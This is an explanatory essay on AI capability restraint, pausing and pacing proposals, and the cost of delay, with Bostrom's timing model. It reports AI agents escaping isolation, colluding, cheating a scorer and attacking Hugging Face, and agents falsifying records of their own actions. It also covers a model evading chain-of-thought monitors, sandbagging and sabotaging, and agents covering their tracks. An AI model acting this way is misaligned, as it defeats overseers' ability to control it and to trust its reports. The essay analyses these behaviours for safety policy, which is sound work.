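# Restraining AI Capabilities and Pressing for International Coordination: Does It Reduce Risk?

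## What capability restraint is and what forms it takes

Capability restraint is the deliberate slowing, limiting or steering of the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work has time to keep up. A company practises it when it delays training its next model until its security is good enough, and a group of governments would practise it if they jointly agreed to cap development. Campaigners asked for a pause as early as 2023, but the idea entered the industry mainstream only in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development on one Saturday that month. A pause goes much further than a slower pace, though public argument often conflates the two.

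### How developers make models, and what could go wrong

Developers train an AI model by feeding it very large datasets and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its basic abilities, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming. Later stages refine the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, finds that recent gains have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation when the model is used. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss a growing share of progress.

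Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, and it depends on specialised chips in large data centres. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about AI risk in his own name, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current performance in about 27 months (a factor of ten is about 3.3 halvings). Inspectors can count chips and find data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm.

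Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is highly capable. Most advocates of restraint fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Writers often treat loss of control as the result of failed alignment, though *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could also lose control through disruption, without any AI system gaining control.

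A milder case shows that AI can be misaligned without humans losing control of it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic harm. As chief executive of Anthropic, he is both an insider and an interested party.

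In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei distinguishes the ordinary use of AI to help with development from the full version, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises it. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* gives two reasons to worry about automated research: risks would arrive sooner, and humans would oversee less of the work.

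Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 a handful of American companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers are behind. Amodei says the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan but detailed account of his second essay on pacing. Progress is fast and has probably sped up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, found continued rapid but uneven improvement and described a plateau, steady progress and sharp acceleration as plausible by 2030. By September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. Google released four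 Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems. Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and the share of code a model writes is at best a rough measure of how much it speeds up research.

### Three factors that depend on one another

The term "capability restraint" comes from a simple model in Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). In the model, every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation estimates where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next step of development would take the frontier. Capability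 restraint holds back or steers development so that the frontier stays inside the range.

Carlsmith illustrates capability restraint with an expedition in a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak torch that shows some of it (risk evaluation). They also need to be able to stand still until they have melted the slime ahead (capability restraint).

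None of the three achieves much alone. Restraint alone leads to what Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure", in which humanity avoids loss of control but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work). With good evaluation but no restraint, a developer recognizes the danger and proceeds anyway. With restraint but no evaluation, it has to guess when to stop and when to start again. Evaluation currently looks like the weakest of the three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. A developer that cannot trust its evaluations has to stop earlier to leave a wider safety margin.

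The model treats capability as one-dimensional, which Carlsmith admits is a simplification. It also begins with one developer. When there are several, each has its own frontier and range, and one developer's caution doesn't stop another from exceeding its own range.

### Six things that go by similar names

A pause stops a defined kind of development for a set time or until certain conditions hold. The best-known proposal is the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, which called for all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause must also specify who takes part, which people tend to leave out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second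 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that this objection seems to concern a pause by America or by Anthropic while China continues, and asks what Amodei would think of one that included everybody.

Pacing slows progress without stopping it. Amodei, for example, proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company has trained a much more capable model. During that time, the law would forbid the company to use the model to advance the next generation, except for safety work, but everything else could continue. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. This second proposal is harder to classify as pacing, because a company that kept missing the safety standard would be paused.

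A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. Many countries' prohibitions on human reproductive cloning work this way in practice. An "indefinite pause" on AI could amount to the same thing if nobody wrote down what would end it.

A limit on particular capabilities rules out one area of AI development and leaves most of it unrestricted. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre proposed that developers build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith likes the idea that restraint can redirect AI development as well as stop it, but he suspects that such tools would deliver less of what people want from advanced AI than Aguirre hopes. A cap on overall capability is a related but cruder form of restraint. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a flexible cap on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence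 could become.

Delaying a model's training has different effects from delaying its release. According to UA.News, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, while smaller research continued. This postpones the existence of a more capable model. The company also put new general releases on hold until it is better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. Holding back a release keeps a model from outside users, including criminals, but thieves can still steal its weights and its developer can still use it, including for research on its successor. A release delay may therefore be just what is needed against misuse, but it does very little to prevent loss of control inside a laboratory.

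Finally, people can prepare the means to slow down without yet slowing down, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but does not ask for a slowdown now. This probably helped it attract signatures. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted more than 1,100 in late July, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,386. Someone who thinks present models are safe can still consistently sign such a request, because the tools take time to build and may be needed quickly.

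### Who holds back, and who says go

Individual restraint means that one company or country holds back without waiting for others. Carlsmith distinguishes two versions, which require very different sacrifices. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety while still finishing first or level. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe or because it wants to set an example. Burning a lead gives a developer no more time than the length of its lead. American labs are only a few months apart, and Anthropic's six weeks are a sizeable part of that gap.

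Collective restraint involves several developers or countries and works through agreement, law or enforcement. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about law within one country, where a state can make rules for all the companies at once. He is much less hopeful about restraint between rival states, which have no such authority above them. The plan in Amodei's first essay also moves from companies to states. First, one company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries coordinate, with government help where the law would otherwise hinder them. Governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

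Any of these arrangements needs a way to stop development and a way to approve the next step once it is judged safe enough. Proposals often neglect the second. Carlsmith insists on it because he expects that governments would struggle to maintain a total stop for decades, given the number of possible defectors and the difficulty of policing algorithms. If a stop is going to end anyway, governments should use the time to do alignment research, much of which needs real AI systems to work on, and to prepare a standard for judging the results. Otherwise the race will resume where it left off. He adds that governments are less likely to adopt a regime that offers no way to proceed.

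The pattern he recommends resembles a responsible scaling policy, a company rule that ties each step up in capability to evidence of safety. The evidence starts with tests. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an earlier defence of such policies, defines a capabilities evaluation as one that checks whether a model could do some task if it were trying to, for example copy itself and survive without human help. In a national system a developer would submit its whole case to a neutral body with the power to refuse, much as an aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. (Between rival states the same review would expose each side's secrets to the other, a problem for any treaty.)

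Some advocates reject approvals altogether. If alignment research on anything like current systems is hopeless, or likely to produce new capabilities, the safest regime approves nothing and leaves the question of restarting for later. Carlsmith grants that such a stop might still be worth having if the danger were extreme enough. The disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which no institutional design will settle.

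### Two hard cases

Export controls on advanced chips slow only a rival. They count as capability restraint when the leader uses its longer lead to work on safety, and are ordinary competition when it does not. Carlsmith's examples of capability restraint include limits on the compute available to a given developer, but if the United States slows China while its own labs run at full speed, the world's most capable model arrives no later and safety teams gain no time. The controls might still lower risk if the rival is the more careless developer, but they would do so by changing who builds the dangerous system first. Amodei wants both pacing at home and firm export controls, a combination China could easily see as an attempt to hold it back. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China calls pacing a "Cold War tactic".

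Suppose that a safety test delays a model's release by a month. The test itself is risk evaluation. It becomes restraint only if a bad result can hold something back, and thezvi doubts that the tests now on offer can do that, since the major labs already test their models before release. Even a test that can hold back a release may not restrain capabilities, if the company spends the month using the finished model to build the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic is trying out a shorter delay at a different point, a rule that keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with safety work exempt. Customers may never notice this delay, but it acts on the loop through which AI speeds up AI research. Where that loop drives progress, the two weeks could restrain capabilities more than a month's delay in release.

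## The argument that failing to press for restraint is itself a risk

Some supporters of capability restraint go further than saying that it would help. They argue that companies, officials and citizens who could press for stronger safety rules, an international agreement or a slower pace, and who choose not to, are taking a risk with everyone's future. The argument has four premises:

1. Making each new generation of AI safe takes time.
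2. At the unrestrained pace, that time may be missing.
3. Restraint can supply the time at a bearable cost.
4. Pressing for restraint makes it more likely.

If all four premises hold, not pressing for restraint leaves an avoidable risk in place. The word "may" makes the second premise easy to accept, since a supporter has to show only a real chance that safety work falls behind. It also limits the conclusion, because a small chance of running out of time justifies precautions that require little sacrifice, while only a large chance could justify very large sacrifices.

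Carlsmith makes the argument most bluntly. He says that if opponents of restraint admit that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, their position in those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". He isn't addressing people who think loss of control is a fantasy, and the argument is unlikely to persuade them, though they might want a slower pace for other reasons, such as bioweapons or mass unemployment.

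### Why doing nothing is not neutral

The present pace of AI development comes from decisions about spending, chips and training schedules, and different decisions would change it, though people often treat that pace as natural and restraint as an interference that needs special justification. Amodei, who opposes a pause, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. If he is right, choosing to continue at full speed also affects the odds.

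AI companies have largely lobbied against government regulation, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If nobody else presses legislators for restraint, they will hear mainly the companies' side.

Both pressing for restraint and staying silent therefore need a justification, but this doesn't shift the burden of proof to the people who stay silent. A surgeon who points out that not operating is also a decision still has to show that the operation will probably leave the patient better off.

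### Why the brakes have to come first

Laws and inspection systems take years to build, and a clear warning may come only months before they are needed. Shakeel Hashim made this argument in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, a response to Amodei's January 2026 essay. Amodei wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later, once the evidence was in. Hashim pointed out that California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT came out. If even a light law takes that long, and powerful AI is one or two years away as Amodei believed, binding rules will arrive too late. Hashim called the plan a "negligently risky bet". By November, Amodei had moved much closer to Hashim's position and was proposing that governments should be able to block training.

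Forecasts by people close to the subject suggest that three years is too long to wait. In September Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. Both could easily be wrong about the timing, but a three-year process would be too slow even if they were wrong by a factor of two.

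The attack includes a small example of a failure to pause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Two weeks later the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has since written a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This settles in advance what responders should do when they are in doubt and have little time and a reason to keep going.

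Amodei objects to starting very early. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently, and studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it applies much less to laws, chip inspections and access for outside evaluators, which people can work on without a capable model.

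### What the agents did in July 2026

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In many of these experiments OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents got around both limits through a package manager, a service for installing software, and used it to leave notes for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company rebuilt the service in early July and restarted its cybersecurity tests before the people responsible understood what the agents had been using the service for. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

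In ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the incident, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some strayed further from the assignment the longer they worked.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By then the agents could already produce the right answers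 by cheating, but they assumed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that scorer. In fact, the scorer OpenAI used made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

The cooperation is more worrying than the damage. Agents divided up the work, and some ran experiments that would ruin their own chance of passing to help what they called the collective. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but took part anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined it, though some agents elsewhere in the record refused. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. They seem to have done this to fool the scorer, without considering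 human readers.

One reading of this incident is that OpenAI needed more care, which would weaken it as evidence that safety work needs more time. OpenAI already had strong safeguards for its public products but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both figures after the event, and it had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so they probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked.

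The other reading fits the record better. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their environment for ways to cheat, and some earned rewards for it. OpenAI recognised the pattern when it reviewed the run after the attack. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the news had not reached the people in charge of the July response. Afterwards the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment, at what it calls "significant cost and delays to frontier research". So the safety work did take time, and OpenAI set aside that time only after an accident.

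The evidence extends beyond one careless company. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's report, from May 2026, drew on internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

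The outside evidence on July also has limits. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and confined it to the week of the attack. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had far too many transcripts to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

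### A better-behaved model that is harder to watch

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, because the model has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed.

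OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide, and that it found no sign of secret codes in the reasoning. But where the flags depend on monitoring, fewer flags could mean better behaviour or better concealment, and the second becomes more likely as monitoring weakens. The timing is also bad, because OpenAI's best reason for thinking it could have stopped the July attack was its monitoring of chains of thought, and within two months it was releasing a model on which that method works less well.

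Fortune (2026) traces the alarm to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers several times before the model writes anything, so more of the work can happen in numbers that nobody reads. The safety experts who spoke up were less concerned about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, warned that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might", and he urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard would restrict how developers build models, but not how fast. His proposal shows that safety can need protection from competition as well as more time.

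### Evidence that safety work can keep up

Anthropic's answer to the shortage of time is to have AI do the alignment research. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the concern that alignment may not keep up now that models help to build their successors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more promising ideas than researchers to try them, which makes people the main constraint today. They built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and improve on the results. The agents did better than human researchers on the problem of how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, which stands in for people trying to supervise an AI smarter than they are.

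In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader test (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). They gave agents ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). The agents devised training methods and data, and had to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not help. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

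These are the company's own results about its own model, but they are the strongest evidence against the claim that there will be too little time for safety work. If AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else, safety work need not fall behind when capabilities advance faster. Carlsmith agrees that automated alignment research helps a great deal, but replies that automated researchers need time too.

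The more serious limitation is that the paper covers only "well-characterized" failures, to use the term in its title. Somebody had already named each of the ten failures and built public tests for it. The July attack combined several problems, including agents adopting goals from strangers on a message board, and OpenAI built a test for compromising infrastructure during ExploitGym only after the attack. Automated researchers can help fix a failure sooner once it can be measured. It is much less clear that they help people notice a new failure sooner, and OpenAI lost seven weeks at that stage between late May and mid-July.

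Anthropic has also reported, in a system card (the safety document it publishes with a model), that it found no sustained doubling of its research speed due to AI. That counts against the fear that recursive self-improvement has already carried capabilities out of reach. But the finding is compatible with a speed-up of 50% or more, and Amodei's account of the months since the summer is much less reassuring. The finding also makes the success with the ten failures look narrower, because if AI were transforming all kinds of research, capability work should have sped up dramatically too. A likely explanation is that AI greatly speeds up tasks with a clear score, which much research, including alignment research, lacks.

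### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind the first two premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that such technologies take decades to transform society because firms, professions and institutions change slowly, however quickly research advances. A sudden improvement in a model's capabilities therefore would not suddenly increase its power over the world, and society would have time to adapt. They expect people to keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

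They prefer policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. These include better defences for computer networks, wide access to AI for the people who run those defences, and better evidence about how AI fails in use. They oppose restraint that keeps AI in a few hands, because they think it would make society more fragile in order to prevent a danger they regard as speculative.

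The July attack on Hugging Face gives both sides some support. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents attacked from inside OpenAI's test environment and no customer had ever used the main model. But Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The victim's ordinary defences worked faster than the developer's oversight, as an advocate of resilience would hope. The damage was real but limited. Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

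The disagreement is about whether an AI system can gain power over the world without firms and institutions first slowly adopting it. In the attack, an AI system did so on a small scale, at least for a few days and over a few systems. Effort is better spent on resilience if such cases stay small, but anyone who expects them to grow has a reason to want restraint as well, since slower AI development would give defenders time to fix their systems before stronger agents arrive. The two policies conflict where restraint would keep the best models from defenders.

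### How much time does alignment need?

Amodei accepts the danger but thinks moderate restraint is enough. He writes that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices, by which he means careful training, better ways to look inside models, and a willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He also believes good practice spreads. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. In September he estimated that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

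thezvi complains that Amodei asserts the central claim and never argues for it. On this reading he has to believe that operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front. thezvi concedes that for today's systems, safeguards do solve most of the problems in practice. That success tells us less about systems that are much more capable than their overseers.

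The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so it probably can't slow down for that long without an international agreement. The project would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland reads Amodei as expecting to rely almost entirely on domestic measures. That reading is a little harsh, because coordination with China is one of the three steps in Amodei's original plan, though it gets little space in his second essay.

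Lifland's modelling also suggests that Amodei's proposals would fall short of his own target. If the waiting period he proposes began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, the project's median estimate is that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gains only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but even the highest is less than half of the one-year minimum of Amodei's range. He would need a stronger measure to reach that minimum, such as a government's power to block training.

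Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so neither estimate of the time needed rests on much experience. The difference still matters for what to press for. If a year is enough, rules in one country might supply it, while a need for many years makes international agreement the main task. (Whether the world should accept years of delay is the subject of "How much delay is worth its cost".)

### When pressing makes things worse

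Someone who accepts everything so far can still doubt the last step. The third premise is about restraint that works, but pressing for restraint may produce a kind that doesn't. For example, a campaign for a careful joint slowdown could lead one country to halt alone, letting a more reckless developer take the lead. The campaign would then have raised the risk even though it made restraint more likely.

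Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that good restraint would lower risk by 10 percentage points and bad restraint would raise it by 5, and that pressing makes good restraint 2 points more likely and bad restraint 3 points more likely. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 points and the expected harm is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 points, so pressing lowers risk by 0.05 points. If bad restraint would instead raise risk by 7 points, the expected harm is 0.21 points and pressing raises risk by 0.01 points, even though good restraint is as likely as before.

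| Campaign | Expected risk removed | Expected risk added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad; bad restraint adds 5 points | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 | 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 | 0.05 points lower |
| Broad; bad restraint adds 7 points | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 | 0.03 × 7 = 0.21 | 0.01 points higher |
| Narrow; bad restraint adds 7 points | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.005 × 7 = 0.035 | 0.065 points lower |

The net effect changes sign when bad restraint adds about 6.7 points, and no one can estimate such a figure to within a point or two. The third row shows a narrower campaign that is half as likely to produce good restraint but much less likely to produce the bad kind. It does better than the broad campaign in either case, so what to ask for can matter more than how hard to push.

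Even an effect of 0.05 percentage points amounts to about four million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive. The example also assumes that both kinds of restraint would replace no restraint. But a demand for a total ban could instead block a sensible agreement that was about to pass and lead to a bad one. In that case, each percentage point of probability that shifts from good restraint to bad adds 0.15 percentage points of risk, because the world loses the 10-point benefit and suffers the 5-point harm.

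People who have tried to influence policy disagree about whether advocates more often ask for too much or too little. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable by calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Hashim warns that when someone predicts catastrophe and then asks for very little, listeners conclude that the warning was hype. Carlsmith supports a large effort on restraint but counts backlash and polarisation among its possible harms. He also rejects the advice of some advocates that the AI safety community should more or less give up technical work and campaign instead. Any estimate of whether campaigning reduces risk should also count the safety progress lost when researchers leave alignment work to do it.

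## How much delay is worth its cost

Even a perfectly run delay does harm. If a safe superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing, some people will die during the delay who could have been saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 15 million in 90 days, the longest waiting period in Amodei's proposal. Civilization would also face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers for longer without the help a safe superintelligence might give. But delay also gives safety researchers time to lower the risk from AI itself. How long to wait depends on how fast that risk falls compared with how fast the other harms build up.

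In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyses this trade-off in detail, and most of his results favour fairly short delays. He counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that one decision-maker can freely choose when superintelligence goes into full use.

### Surgery rather than Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to the comparison some critics make with Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe. Without the operation, the patient's chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient might also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

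His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, for a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

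The general version uses four quantities. The yearly risk of death is m0 before launch and m1 after a successful one, and the quality of life is q0 before and q1 after. At a constant yearly risk m, a person can expect 1/m more years, so never launching is worth q0/m0 and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better when

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

If later life is twice as good as life now, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33.3%. The 97% figure therefore comes mostly from the assumption that success would make lives 35 times longer. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, while most people who want restraint would choose something in between.

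### Waiting for the risk to fall

In the next model the decision-maker can wait while safety work reduces the risk. The risk starts at p0 and falls by a fixed percentage each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. (A fall of 10% a year gives r = 0.105.) Bostrom finds the launch date that maximises average life expectancy:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of the delays listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

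| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

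(The paper also prints 14.3 years for a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, but its own formula gives about 31 years.)

The longest delays are justified when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. If the risk falls very fast, a short wait removes most of it. If it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little and people keep dying in the meantime.

The table doesn't show how much risk remains at launch. In this model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), whatever the starting risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that threshold is an 18.6% chance of killing everybody. Reaching it takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and 15.9 years if it starts at 99%.

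But launching somewhat later would do little harm, even by the model's own measure. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting 15 years instead of 9.4 lowers life expectancy from about 910 years to about 876, a loss of less than 4%, and cuts the risk at launch from 18.6% to 10.3%. Someone who gave even modest weight to anything besides the lifespans of people alive today would probably choose the longer wait.

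### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then has the decision-maker discount the future, so that a year of life counts for less the further away it is. At his medium rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as about 33, and the ordinary 40 years count as about 18. Success is then worth less than twice the status quo, instead of 35 times, and the 97% limit in the launch-or-never model falls to 44%.

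A better quality of life after launch favors launching sooner, since every year of delay postpones the improvement. But this effect is limited. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is wrong whenever the risk is above 34%, even if life after launch would be infinitely good. Above that level, waiting increases the chance of a good outcome at a faster rate than death and discounting reduce its value.

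He also allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot, which suggests that they value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics. The table adds each change on top of the last:

| Starting AI risk and yearly fall | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | And later life twice as good | And with caution |
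|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | At once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 1% | At once | 29.1 years | At once | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the answers without overturning the basic result. That is fair when safety work makes steady progress and the starting risk is high, but much less convincing when progress is slow. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero as the values change, so the model is almost no help in that case.

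### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety work is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once it exists but is not yet in full use, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes very fast progress for the first weeks or months of that period, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pace before the system existed, and very slow progress after that.

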